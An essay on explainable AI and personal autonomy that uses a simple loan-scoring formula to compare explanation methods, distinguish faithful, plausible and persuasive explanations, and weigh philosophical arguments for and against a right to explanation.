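# Explainable AI and User Empowerment: Whether Explanations Help People Make Autonomous, Informed Decisions

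## What does explainable AI offer its users?

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making AI systems understandable to people. The term is about half a century old and comes from work on expert systems, programs that reached conclusions by applying rules their designers had written. MYCIN, a 1970s prototype for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list the rules behind a diagnosis. Most AI systems today learn from data instead, so they have no hand-written rules to list. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) describes current work as a second wave, set off by the popularity of machine learning.

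Explainable AI is meant to help two groups of people. People who use a system's advice to make decisions, such as doctors reading a risk score, should be able to judge that advice before acting on it. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 articles on user studies, argues that people must be able to understand and scrutinise AI outputs to make informed decisions. An informed decision here means one based on an accurate and sufficient understanding of the relevant facts. People whom a system makes decisions about should be able to find out why, object when the reason is a bad one, and plan accordingly. Both aims rest on a moral claim about autonomy, the ability to shape one's life and choices according to one's own goals and reasons.

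### What makes a model opaque

The developers of a machine-learning system choose the type of model, the learning algorithm and the training data, but training sets the model's parameters, the numbers (often very many) that turn an input into an output. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, traces opacity to developers' lack of control over these values. Inspecting the parameters does not help much, because they interact in ways that make it nearly impossible to follow an input through to its output. The lack of control also makes machine learning attractive, because training can find subtle solutions that no programmer would have thought of.

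Zednik, following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, adds that a system is opaque only relative to a particular person, who lacks the knowledge needed to explain what it does. Another person may have that knowledge, or may need a different kind. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, sets out three sources of opacity that the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016. A company may conceal how its system works, the person examining the system may lack the technical training to understand it, or the system's mathematics may not correspond to any reasoning a human could follow, however expert. Publishing the details would address concealment, and teaching would address the lack of training. Most technical work in XAI is aimed at the mismatch between the mathematics and human reasoning.

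### A loan small enough to check by hand

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this formula:

Score = 2 × income in €10,000s − 3 × missed payments in the last two years − 1 × credit lines opened in the last year

The bank approves a loan at a score of 5 or more. Ana earns €40,000, missed one payment and opened two credit lines. Her score is 8 − 3 − 2 = 3, and the bank refuses her.

Anyone who has the formula can see why Ana was refused. Liao and Varshney call a model like this directly interpretable, and they note that on well-structured data with meaningful inputs such models can sometimes predict as well as opaque ones. But the bank keeps the formula secret, so to Ana it is as opaque as a neural network. A lender may have a reason for this secrecy. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, point out that explaining a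 low score on a hiring test may enable candidates to game the test. The example uses a small formula so that the reader can compare any explanation of Ana's refusal with what actually produced it, which hardly anyone can do with a large neural network.

### Who is asking

Three people have an interest in how the bank's system works, and they want to know different things about it.

The loan officer is an *advised user*, someone who makes a decision after seeing an AI system's advice. Zednik also uses the example of a loan-risk system, in which the officer receives an output of 0.794. Someone has to tell the officer that this number means a fairly high risk. The officer will also want to know whether to follow the system's advice in this case, since the system may have missed something obvious in the file.

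Ana is a *decision subject*, a person about whom an AI system makes or helps make a decision. She never sees the number and has no interest in its scale. She wants to know which facts about her affected the decision, whether the bank has them right, and what would have led the bank to say yes.

Explanations can help developers find and fix faults. Zednik retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks in photographs. It seemed to work well until someone noticed that the friendly tanks had all been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud. An explanation that marked the parts of each picture the network relied on would have highlighted the sky, and the developer could then have collected better photographs.

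Writing on explainable AI often fails to distinguish between these people. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) gives the example of an insurance company with an AI tool for pricing policies, and counts the employee who operates the tool, the company's director and the clients all as "users". Calling them all users hides a possible conflict, since the clients may well want things the director would rather not give them. One person can also have more than one role. If Ana asks a chatbot how to improve her chances next time, she is an advised user of the chatbot and still a decision subject of the bank.

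Researchers have served some of these people better than others. Liao and Varshney observe that many XAI methods began mainly as tools for developers and researchers to inspect their own models, and that it is often unclear whether the methods suit anyone else.

### Four ways to explain the refusal

People want explanations to answer different questions. Starting from this idea, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM for *Questioning the AI* and matched the available explanation methods to the questions each can answer: why the system gave this output, why it didn't give another, what would have to change to get another, and what would happen if some input were different. Most of these methods are post-hoc, meaning they produce the explanation after the output, either through a separate procedure or by having the model write one.

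*Feature attribution* explains why a model produced its output by giving each input a number for how much it contributed. LIME, a widely used method, makes slightly altered copies of Ana's application, runs the model on all of them and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights are the explanation. The bank's score is already a weighted sum, so LIME would recover its weights of 2, −3 and −1. For a more complicated model, LIME's weighted sum would only be an approximation that holds for applicants similar to Ana.

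SHAP, another popular method, starts from a reference score, usually an average, and divides the gap between that score and Ana's among the inputs. For a weighted sum, each input's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between Ana's value and the reference value. If the reference applicant earns €35,000, has missed no payments and has opened one credit line, the reference score is 6. Ana's income then contributes +1, her missed payment −3 and her credit lines −1, which together account for the drop from 6 to 3. If the reference applicant instead earns €55,000 with otherwise the same record, the reference score is 10 and Ana's income contributes −3. Both calculations are correct, so whether Ana is told that her income helped or hurt her depends on the choice of reference, which she will probably never hear about.

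A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to differ for the output to be different. For example, Ana would have scored 5 with an income of €50,000, 6 with no missed payment, or 5 with no new credit lines. Any one of these changes would have got her the loan. The algorithms that generate counterfactuals usually look for the smallest change, but somebody has to decide how many euros of income count as the same size of change as one missed payment. A counterfactual also doesn't disclose the rest of the formula. If the bank mentions only the €50,000, Ana doesn't find out that it counts credit lines. Whether she can act on a counterfactual is a question of recourse, which is a decision subject's ability to get a better decision by changing something within their power.

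The bank could also show Ana *similar past cases*. Ben earned €40,000, missed one payment and opened three credit lines; he scored 2 and did not get a loan either. His case is true but misleading, because Ana may conclude that €40,000 is too little. Clara is a better example, because she had the same income and number of credit lines as Ana but no missed payment, and she scored 6 and got the loan. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) remark in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* that examples have to help a person see where the boundary lies, and that examples picked at random may not help at all.

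Finally, a language model can write a *rationale* in ordinary prose. Given Ana's file and the refusal, it might write: "Your recent repayment history and new borrowing suggest that a further loan could put your finances under strain." This is easier to read than a row of numbers, but it leaves out income, one of the three inputs, and adds a motive, concern for Ana's finances, that is not in the formula. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that free-text explanations are easier to understand because, unlike highlighted passages, they need not stick to the words of the input. The same freedom also allows a rationale to depart from the actual basis for the decision.

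Liao and Varshney grant that most post-hoc methods only approximate the model they explain. They also acknowledge that critics have long preferred models that can be understood without such methods, because an approximation will leave out some cases and may misdescribe what the model computes. They defend the methods on practical grounds, arguing that a rough rule is enough for someone who only wants to predict what the system will do next, though someone diagnosing a fault may need the whole causal chain. This seems right, but Ana cannot tell whether a rule is rough or wrong.

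### Reasoning traces and their summaries

Chatbots have added a form of explanation that nobody designed for Ana's situation. Many language models now write a *reasoning trace*, or working text, before they answer. Unlike a rationale, which comes after the decision, a trace can influence the answer. However, *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reviews earlier findings that factors absent from the trace can also shape the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats a trace as faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on, and as weak evidence if researchers can alter it and get much the same answer.

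The reasoning text that users see is often a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, states that the visible text is never the raw trace and that a different model writes the summary. Newer Claude models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw text but offers a summary to developers who ask for one, according to its guide *Reasoning models*. Google hid the raw traces of its Gemini models too, and VentureBeat reported in *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* that developers on Google's forum called this a "massive regression" because they had used the traces to find where an answer went wrong.

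Readers can do much more with some summaries than with others. Anthropic's sample shows three divisions for finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, which anyone can redo. OpenAI's sample, about the capital of France, describes a decision to keep the answer brief instead of adding a hint of Parisian charm. Showing the raw text instead would not necessarily help the general public. The programmer Armin Ronacher regrets that companies hide traces, but he wrote in August 2026 that traces from open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, can be long and confusing. He said this is probably a good reason to keep traces separate from the answer.

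Suppose Ana asks a chatbot whether she should close a credit line before applying again, and it advises her to do so. Closing one would not help, because the bank counts lines opened in the past year. The model's reasoning trace may include the mistaken assumption that the bank counts open lines. A summary such as "Considering how credit lines affect approval" would omit that assumption, which Ana needed to see to recognize the error.

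### Faithful, plausible, persuasive

Three terms distinguish the separate ways in which all these explanations can succeed or fail. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines two of them for explanations that language models give of their own answers, and the definitions also apply to the other kinds of explanation.

A *faithful* explanation correctly reports what produced the system's output. Suppose the bank writes to Ana: "The two credit lines you opened lowered your credit score as much as a €10,000 drop in income would have." This is correct, since either would lower her score by two points. Ana finds it absurd because she thinks two lenders' willingness to give her credit counts in her favour, and she is no more ready to accept the refusal than before. The explanation is faithful but has neither of the other properties.

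A *plausible* explanation sounds right to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. "You have not been in your present job for long enough" would sound right to Ana, who changed jobs in the spring and knows that banks care about job history, even though the formula has no input for employment. The explanation does not persuade her that the decision is fair, because she thinks the rule itself is unfair, so she writes a complaint about a rule that the bank does not have.

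A *persuasive* explanation makes its reader more likely to accept the output. Suppose the bank tells Ana, "Your delinquency-adjusted liquidity profile fell outside our tolerance band." This corresponds to nothing in the formula, and Ana does not understand it well enough for it to sound right. She still drops the matter, because she assumes that a bank that uses calculations like these must know what it is doing.

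There is nothing wrong with persuasion when the output is correct. A persuasive explanation misleads when acceptance rises for wrong outputs too. Say the missed payment belonged to another customer and landed in Ana's file by mistake. Her score should have been 6, and the refusal is an error. The liquidity profile would quiet her just as well in this case. "A missed payment cost you three points" would send her to her bank statements. (That second sentence is faithful, by the way, even though Ana never missed a payment: it correctly reports what went into the score. *Measuring AI Reasoning* makes the same point about traces, which can reflect what a model relied on and still be incorrect.)

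Agarwal and colleagues argue that the way developers train language models favours plausibility. The models learn from a vast amount of human writing and then from human feedback on their answers, and both teach them to produce text that people find coherent. Neither step ordinarily compares an explanation with the computation behind the answer. So a fluent account of a decision is weak evidence of how it was made, perhaps weaker than when programs could only list their rules.

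### What explanations are for

Langer and colleagues identified 29 aims for explanations in more than 100 publications, along with the people likely to hold each aim. Understanding is one of these aims, and in their scheme an explanation can serve the others only through it. Better decisions matter most to advised users. Contestation, the chance to dispute a decision, matters most to people like Ana. Liao and Varshney name contestation and recourse as what affected groups want from explanations. The aims also include trust and adoption, which Langer and colleagues list as "acceptance".

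Their tally also shows that much of this was untested. They cite nine publications for autonomy, and apparently none tested the claim empirically. Trust was a far more common aim, with 78 publications cited, but 67 of those offered no test. Of the 11 that did, two found that explanations helped, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive. These figures date from 2021, and many experiments have followed.

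Langer and colleagues distinguish between a system having a desired property and people knowing whether it does. A regulator can learn from an explanation that a system is unfair, but the explanation doesn't make the system any fairer. They think explanations can do more for autonomy, because understanding an output better can itself enable a user to decide more autonomously based on it.

Trust and adoption need scrutiny because they can serve the provider without helping the user. Langer and colleagues assign acceptance to regulators and to the organisations that deploy a system, but not to users. The deploying organisations' worst fear is that people will reject a system that works. Langer and colleagues describe trust as something to calibrate. Mueller and colleagues agree that an explanation should raise trust only where the system deserves it, and they consider well-founded mistrust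 an equally good result. Other writers are less careful. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of a company that explains its decisions to rejected job applicants, and lists gaining their trust as one of the benefits to the company. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) observes that managers use explanations to justify a system's outputs to customers, and that their need to build trust may conflict with what others require. If Ana's bank judged its refusal letters by how few people appealed, it would rate the letter about the liquidity profile best, even when the missed payment was somebody else's.

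## Do people need explanations to govern their own lives?

Nine publications in Langer and colleagues' survey gave autonomy as an aim of explanation. The philosopher Bram Vaassen notes in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) that these publications focused on the people who deploy AI systems and left out people like Ana, whom the systems' decisions affect. Vaassen and another philosopher, Kate Vredenburgh, each argued that year that the people affected need explanations too, because they cannot otherwise plan around the decisions that shape their lives.

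The case for explanations depends somewhat on which philosophical account of autonomy is right. According to John Christman, people are autonomous if they accept how they came by their beliefs and desires. Joseph Raz, Michael Bratman and others stress control over the course of one's life, and Vaassen uses the word in this sense. Suppose a student picks political science over physics because she believes, reasonably but wrongly, that it will help her get a government job. Christman could call her choice autonomous, but she has less control over her life than she thinks. Vaassen points out that even Christman makes an exception for someone whose false belief comes from a manipulator. But keeping a hiring rule secret is not the same as lying about it, so the case for explanations is easier to make if autonomy means control over one's life.

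### The best hiring system anyone could build

Vaassen starts from an account of causes common in the philosophy of science, in which one thing explains another if changing the first, while leaving other causes alone, changes the second or its probability. Ana's new credit lines explain her refusal in this sense because she would have got the loan without them, given the same income and payment record. Vaassen defines a system as opaque to a person to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp such causes. It doesn't matter how the code represents them. A hiring system may favour people with good reference letters even if it contains no explicit rule about the letters.

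The argument also assumes that people prepare for the decisions that matter most to them, for example by choosing a degree, and that they can prepare well only if they know what affects those decisions. An opaque system, by definition, leaves them without that knowledge. So opacity in life-changing decisions weakens people's control over their own lives. If autonomy has moral weight, this is a moral reason to reduce opacity.

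Vaassen imagines GOV-1, a system that selects candidates for all government jobs from a questionnaire, to separate this harm from the usual complaints about black boxes. No team of people, other algorithm or combination of the two would choose better. The public trusts it, applicants can have a non-AI process reconsider their case, and the government answers for its mistakes. But it is unclear how GOV-1 weighs the answers. A student who wants a government job can't tell whether to work for higher grades or join an exchange programme, or whether it was a mistake to leave the student union for an extra maths course. She also can't judge whether the job is worth having less time for a family, friendships or learning the sitar, because she doesn't know what getting it would take. She is also less responsible for the result, because people are responsible for outcomes that depend reliably on what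 they intend.

Vaassen thinks the student needs to know only the patterns that hold across most circumstances, such as that a university degree is almost essential. A list of the nodes that became active inside the network would be accurate but useless to her, and it would not help her to learn that a Twitter handle without numerals slightly improves the chances of one narrow group of applicants. Vaassen thinks researchers can look for the broader patterns by varying the system's inputs and observing its outputs, without examining its inner workings.

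The GOV-1 example shows that a system can be accurate, fair and accountable and still leave people unable to plan, but it does not show that an explanation would always help them. If GOV-1 combined thousands of weak patterns, none of which held for most applicants, the government might have no useful advice to give a student. Vaassen accepts that whether explanations would help is an open empirical question, which researchers have to investigate for each system.

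Vaassen also admits that disclosure has drawbacks. If GOV-1 favoured graduates of expensive private universities, announcing the fact would mostly help families who could afford the fees. Criteria can also stop working once people know them. If students join the debate club to please GOV-1 rather than to learn to argue, membership will become a worse sign of who argues well. He therefore offers his argument as one reason for transparency, which other reasons may outweigh.

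### Rules for people who cannot leave

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) makes the stronger claim that institutions often have a duty to explain. She illustrates the wrong with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which Josef K. is executed without learning the charge against him or the rules of the court. She also cites IMPACT, a complex and proprietary model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

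Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. On this view, such a limit is justified only if it protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat, and protects it better than the alternatives would. The burden it imposes must also be one that nobody could reasonably reject.

She has in mind an interest in *informed self-advocacy*, which consists of three abilities. *Representation* is the ability to explain one's interests and values to the people who make the rules. Ana might tell her bank that counting new credit lines punishes people for shopping around. *Agency* is the ability to plan around existing rules. If Ana knew the formula, she could wait until her two credit lines were more than a year old, which would raise her score to 5. *Accountability* is the ability to get mistakes and unfairness corrected,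 such as another customer's missed payment being recorded as hers. Agency partly depends on accountability, since it makes little sense to plan for years around a rule if you cannot correct an error in how somebody applies it.

Vredenburgh argues that people have this interest because they live under hierarchical institutions. In a hierarchy, some people have authority over others and knowledge is scattered, so those at the top may abuse their power or not know whom a rule hurts. Hierarchies are also useful, and she thinks an institution owes explanations only if people cannot reasonably avoid it, either because it coerces them or because it distributes goods they can hardly do without. Punishment is the clearest case. Most people agree that the state may punish only those who had a chance to obey the law, which requires that they had some way of knowing it.

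Representation and accountability need a *normative explanation*, which states the rule and the main reasons for it. The US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing net neutrality in 2017. If it had asked only whether providers should treat all internet traffic equally, most citizens would have had nothing to say. Agency needs a *causal explanation*, which states the rule and general facts about what causes the outcomes the rule is meant to favour. For Ana, this might include the three things the bank counts and, if true, that taking on several new debts at once makes people more likely to fall behind.

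Vaassen wants people to know which inputs change the system's output, while Vredenburgh's generalisations are about causes in the world, such as what leads people to repay. She thinks knowing these causes reduces gaming. A university that knows only that a ranking counts recreational facilities will build a gym, whereas one that knows what improves students' welfare has some reason to improve it. If Ana knows only what leads people to repay, she may become a better borrower in a way the formula doesn't measure, so Vredenburgh wants her to have the rule as well.

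Most rejected job applicants would need an explanation to defend themselves, though a piece of evidence is sometimes enough. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. He was qualified, but all the jobs required a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father, and they would need to know why the employer considered the test relevant before they could see what might be wrong with using it.

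The hardest problem for Vredenburgh's argument is how to provide useful explanations at a reasonable cost. An accurate explanation of a complex system may be too difficult to follow, a simple one may be too inaccurate to act on, and one tailored to each person may cost too much to produce. She proposes explaining the rules in general terms and giving people free access to experts, much as welfare offices provide caseworkers. When Indiana automated decisions about welfare eligibility, people received notices citing a "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing. Sometimes a general description is enough by itself. The Australian government used an algorithm that spread people's yearly income evenly across the year's fortnights, and so sent mistaken debt notices to people with irregular work. Once campaigners had publicised the method,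 recipients could challenge their notices without further details of their own case.

The mistake in Ana's file is different, because if the bank told her only that missed payments count against applicants, she would have no reason to suspect that her file contained one. She needs to see the entry or have an expert look it up. Vredenburgh allows more personal explanations where an error would seriously harm the person, such as in credit decisions. But the more personal the explanations are, the less Vredenburgh can rely on high-level rules to limit the burden of providing them.

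### Human decisions and AI advice

Neither argument depends on a machine making the decision. Kafka's court was opaque though it used no computers, and Vaassen remarks that GOV-1 would raise the same problem if people carried out its procedure. In *Explanation and Agency* (2022), Fleur Jongepier and Esther Keymolen argue that people have a general moral right to an explanation of choices that significantly affect them and that they do not understand. Automated decisions fall under this right when they affect a person's deliberative agency, roughly the capacity to think through what to do and act on it. On their account, whether a doctor or an algorithm made the choice is not in itself a reason for or against requiring an explanation.

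Treating human and AI decision-makers alike also limits what anyone can ask of an AI system. Hiring committees tell rejected applicants that their references were unconvincing, without describing the members' brain activity, and applicants can use that explanation. Vaassen thinks a similarly coarse explanation is often enough for a machine's decision, although it need not refer to beliefs and goals. An unconscious bias against foreign-sounding names, for example, is a robust pattern in a committee's decisions that no member would give as a reason, but applicants would certainly want to know about it.

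An advised user, such as the loan officer, has a different problem, because she is the one making the decision. *Autonomy by Design* (2025), by Stefan Buijsman, Sarah Carter and Juan Pablo Bermúdez, divides autonomy within a field of work or skill into two parts. Skilled competence is the ability to make informed judgements in the field, and authentic value-formation is the ability to arrive at values in that field that are really one's own. AI advice can weaken the user's competence if nothing reliably warns her when the advice fails. It can also affect how she forms her values, by shifting what she cares about without her noticing. A loan officer who sees a risk score in every file might gradually stop caring about anything the score leaves out, such as what a loan would do for a family.

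An explanation of the score could help with the first problem by showing the officer that the system missed something. It is less clear that an explanation would help with the second, because even a perfectly faithful account of how the system computes the risk of default would keep her attention on that risk.

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, add that a user advised by an AI system cannot properly be responsible for her decision unless an explanation of its recommendation is available to her. Organisations often put a person in charge of an AI system's outputs so that somebody is answerable for them. If Baum and colleagues are right, an officer who approves scores without access to an explanation is poorly placed to be answerable for them, even though she formally signs off on each one.

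### Judging systems by what they do

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Elanor Taylor (2023) accepts much of the case for explanations. She lists autonomy among the goods they promote, and she thinks they can help even people who cannot change the result. For example, someone who learns they were refused health insurance because of an existing illness can look for a different insurer or vote for a different healthcare system. But she doubts whether anyone can supply the explanations these goods require.

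Taylor argues that with complex systems, it may be impossible to find out reliably what made the difference to a decision, and that knowing this is often not enough. Suppose a lender turns someone down for having a short loan history. The lender might count loan history because it indicates responsible borrowing, or merely because it goes with being well off, which would be less fair. To judge the refusal, the applicant needs to know why the lender uses that criterion. But an automated system has no reasons of its own, and Taylor compares asking it for them to blaming a tree for dropping a branch on a car. She also thinks the right would be radical, because it would subject banks, hospitals and police forces to much more scrutiny than actuaries and bank managers faced.

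Taylor therefore proposes evaluating automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich or leads to racist judicial policies, that is reason enough to object to it, however it works internally. She compares this to the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists think.

Taylor's point about reasons seems weaker against Vredenburgh than it first appears, because Vredenburgh wants reasons from the institution that uses the software, and institutions do have reasons. Taylor observes that companies tend to keep theirs secret, but the purpose of a right to explanation would be to stop them. Still, if a model learned by itself that some pattern predicts loan default, the bank's only reason for relying on the pattern may be that it works.

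Information about outcomes also protects some goods better than others. An auditor can detect discrimination by comparing a system's decisions across groups, without an explanation of any single decision, but autonomy is harder to protect this way. An auditor of GOV-1 would find excellent civil servants and no bias, but the student would still not know which courses to take. Taylor acknowledges that a developed version of her proposal would have to show how information about outcomes can protect autonomy.

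In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject the right for most cases and most kinds of explanation. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, one based on public reason (roughly, the idea that those in power owe citizens a justification they could accept), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. They argue that, depending on the version, people don't need the right, can't get what it is meant to provide, or would do better to pursue the same benefits by other means. Ana's case illustrates how this could be true. If she could inspect her file, she would find the misplaced payment without learning anything about the formula. An independent appeal might correct the error even if she never saw the file.

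Karlan and Kugelberg also object to demanding more justification for certain automated decisions than for comparable policies based on social or natural science. This objection is weaker against Jongepier and Keymolen, and against Vredenburgh, because none of them limits the right to explanation to decisions made by machines. But extending the right to every institution makes it more demanding, which strengthens Taylor's worry about its radical scope.

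They concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right. This argument depends partly on how often such cases occur, which is hard to measure because people who receive no explanation don't find out about the mistakes that only an explanation would have exposed.

### When nobody can write the criteria in advance

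Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, start from informed self-advocacy but deny that it leads to a general right to explanation. They argue that an explanation serves self-advocacy only if it is reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (someone else can check it). Ana's bank could easily give such an explanation, because it set its criteria beforehand and anyone with the formula can redo the calculation. Cordasco and Véliz contrast this with what they call open-ended decision environments, where the decision-maker has to discover the criteria. In these environments, they argue, reliability and verifiability conflict with accuracy.

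A panel choosing the head of a research institute, for example, may learn what the job needs only by talking to the candidates. If it must later prove that it applied criteria anyone can check, it has an incentive to ignore what it learned and choose by publication counts. Cordasco and Véliz hold that this conflict arises in human decision-making and has a structural counterpart in AI systems. They argue that requiring full explanations would systematically make decisions worse, so the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to them. They accept that people are sometimes owed such explanations, but on grounds of legality, fairness and trust.

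Vaassen discusses a similar worry from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, that experts who must explain themselves to the public may limit themselves to reasons the public can appreciate. People often use machine learning because it finds patterns that humans miss, so limiting it in the same way could mean a considerable loss.

This objection challenges Vredenburgh's proposal to let a complex model decide and to explain its decisions by a simpler rule. Suppose the rule gives the same answer as the model for 9,500 of 10,000 applicants. The other 500 would get an explanation that doesn't fit their outcome, and even for the 9,500, the model may have reached its answer on different grounds. Vredenburgh regards false explanations as useless or harmful. When a process allows only rough explanations, her view depends on the stakes. She would rule out opaque procedures for high-stakes harms and entitlements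 if people have no chance to learn how to comply with the rules, but would accept more abstract explanations for benefits. So she would give up some accuracy, at least where an institution can punish people or withhold what they are entitled to.

How widely the objection applies depends on how many decisions are open-ended. Lending is probably less open-ended than hiring, because it is fairly clear what it means to repay a loan and much less clear what makes a good civil servant. Buijsman (2026) reports in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that empirical studies have not found a clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability in AI models. This is useful evidence against a general conflict, but it may be weak evidence against Cordasco and Véliz, since a study can only measure accuracy if somebody has already settled what the right answers are.

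Another group of critics would replace explanations with justifications. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that an algorithm should provide understanding of why its decision is correct, and that this helps people avoid bad outcomes better than transparency does. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) also puts justifiability ahead of explainability. The proposal resembles Vredenburgh's normative explanations, which also give reasons for a decision without reporting every step that led to it. Demanding a justification would help Ana with the mistake in her file, since a payment she never missed cannot justify refusing her. It would be less helpful for planning. If the bank justified the refusal by her short time in her job, and this does predict default, she might stay in the job for two years and find that her score had not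 changed.

### The people between the output and the outcome

Buijsman, a philosopher at TU Delft, replies to earlier critics who consider accuracy sufficient. Alex London, for example, argues that medicine has often used treatments without knowing why they work, and that preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one can leave diseases undiagnosed. Buijsman argues that even someone who cares only about outcomes should want explanations in many cases. His reply does not address Taylor, Karlan and Kugelberg, or Cordasco and Véliz.

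He points out that a system's accuracy differs from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. In an experiment by Max Schemmer and colleagues, participants had to spot deceptive hotel reviews, a task the AI system got right 86% of the time. Participants were right 55.5% of the time without the system and 53.9% with it, because those who had it stuck to their own answer in 72% of disagreements. In another experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess job candidates with AI help. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort. People can therefore lose the benefit of good advice by ignoring it or by relying on it too much.

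Explanations would not necessarily solve the problem, and Buijsman reports that common methods such as feature attribution bring little or no improvement. He argues that participants in these studies did not come to understand the system any better either, so the studies provide little evidence about what real understanding would do. That may be right, but it also means that the most common methods don't support his argument. He relies more on a few experiments in which explanations made the advice easier to check and people followed wrong advice less often.

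His other argument is that explanations can help people correct mistakes. Tesla's driving software once took the full moon for an orange traffic light. That error was easy to diagnose from the outside, but many are subtler, and engineers might fix them better if they knew why they occurred. People affected by a decision can report errors too. For some complaints they need only access to the data, but someone who accepts the bank's facts and disputes its conclusion needs to know how it reached that conclusion. An opaque system could therefore start out more accurate than an explainable one and end up worse, because nobody can find out what to correct.

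Buijsman grants that if an opaque system still produces better results after all this, there is no outcome-based argument against it. His reply therefore makes the need for explanations depend on experiments whose results could go against him. Taylor could accept this reply and keep her position by measuring the outcomes of the whole arrangement, including the people in it.

Because current methods cannot properly explain complex systems, he recommends keeping those systems' output out of the final decision. He describes a system for suspected sepsis that proposes hypotheses and further tests but leaves the diagnosis to the doctor, who can explain it using the test results. He also describes a health insurer that automatically pays claims that score high enough and sends the rest to an employee, who judges them without AI assistance. Anyone whose claim is rejected can get an explanation from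 a person.

Ana's bank could copy the insurer by approving high scores automatically and having the loan officer assess everyone else afresh. This works less well for GOV-1 because the number of government jobs is limited. Giving a job automatically to a high scorer means someone else doesn't get it, whereas paying one valid insurance claim doesn't normally prevent the insurer from paying another.

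### Which premises are in dispute

Hardly any of these critics deny that people have an interest in planning their lives and correcting mistakes. Taylor counts autonomy as a benefit of explanations, and Cordasco and Véliz start from self-advocacy.

Vaassen and Taylor disagree partly about whether true and usable explanations exist. Vaassen hopes to find robust patterns by comparing inputs and outputs, while Taylor doubts that complex systems reliably yield even these. Some of their disagreement arises because they use the word "explanation" differently. Taylor often means the reasons behind a criterion, while Vaassen asks only what a person could change. A student can decide whether to join an exchange programme without knowing GOV-1's reasons, but a citizen probably needs them to decide whether GOV-1 is fair.

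They also disagree about whether alternatives could serve the same purposes. Audits, appeals and access to one's own file are good alternatives for finding errors and bias, but the critics have less to offer for planning. Buijsman mentions proposals to publish a system's goals, performance and known biases without explaining individual decisions. This would help people object to the system as a whole and might give them a rough idea of what it looks for, but it would not tell the student how much her grades count. The case for explanations is therefore stronger when it rests on planning than on catching mistakes, though Karlan and Kugelberg could reply that this is a reason to publish criteria for some decisions, and not yet a reason for a general right to explanations.

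The remaining disagreement is about values, namely how much accuracy a society should give up so that people can govern their own lives, if explaining decisions makes them less accurate. Buijsman cites the legal scholar Denise Meyerson and the philosopher Catriona Mackenzie, who hold that defendants should have a chance to be heard even when the court would reach the right result without hearing them. People who agree will want explanations even from GOV-1, while those who think procedures matter only for their results will want to know how many worse civil servants the explanations would lead to.

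Vredenburgh suggests that people would have less need of a personal explanation from any one lender if lenders used a variety of scoring models. Ana could apply to another bank. If all the banks bought the same model, applying elsewhere wouldn't help her, and she would need to know what the model counted.

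## How can we tell whether an explanation has empowered its user?

Vaassen and Buijsman both leave part of their case for experiments to settle, so it matters what those experiments measure. *Exploring Effectiveness of Explanations for Appropriate Trust* (Verhagen, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2022) reports three aims that Wang and Yin set for explanations: people should understand the model better, recognise how uncertain its predictions are, and trust it appropriately. These aims suggest testing whether the user can predict what the system will do, whether her confidence matches how often she is right, and whether she can tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones. Autonomy also calls for testing whether she can act on what she has learned, because people like the student hoping for a government job want explanations in order to plan.

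### Predicting the system

To test prediction, a researcher shows people explanations of some decisions and then asks them what the system would decide in new cases.

Prediction score = new cases predicted correctly ÷ new cases shown

Suppose the bank tells Ana only that she would have got the loan with an income of €50,000. The researcher then describes Dora, who earns €50,000, missed one payment and opened three credit lines. Ana predicts that Dora will get the loan, but Dora scores 10 − 3 − 3 = 4 and the bank refuses her. With the full formula, Ana would have predicted the refusal.

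A prediction score means little without a comparison. If a bank refuses 70% of applicants, someone who always answers "refused" will score 70% without understanding anything. Researchers can correct for this by using equal numbers of approvals and refusals, and by testing a second group that saw no explanations.

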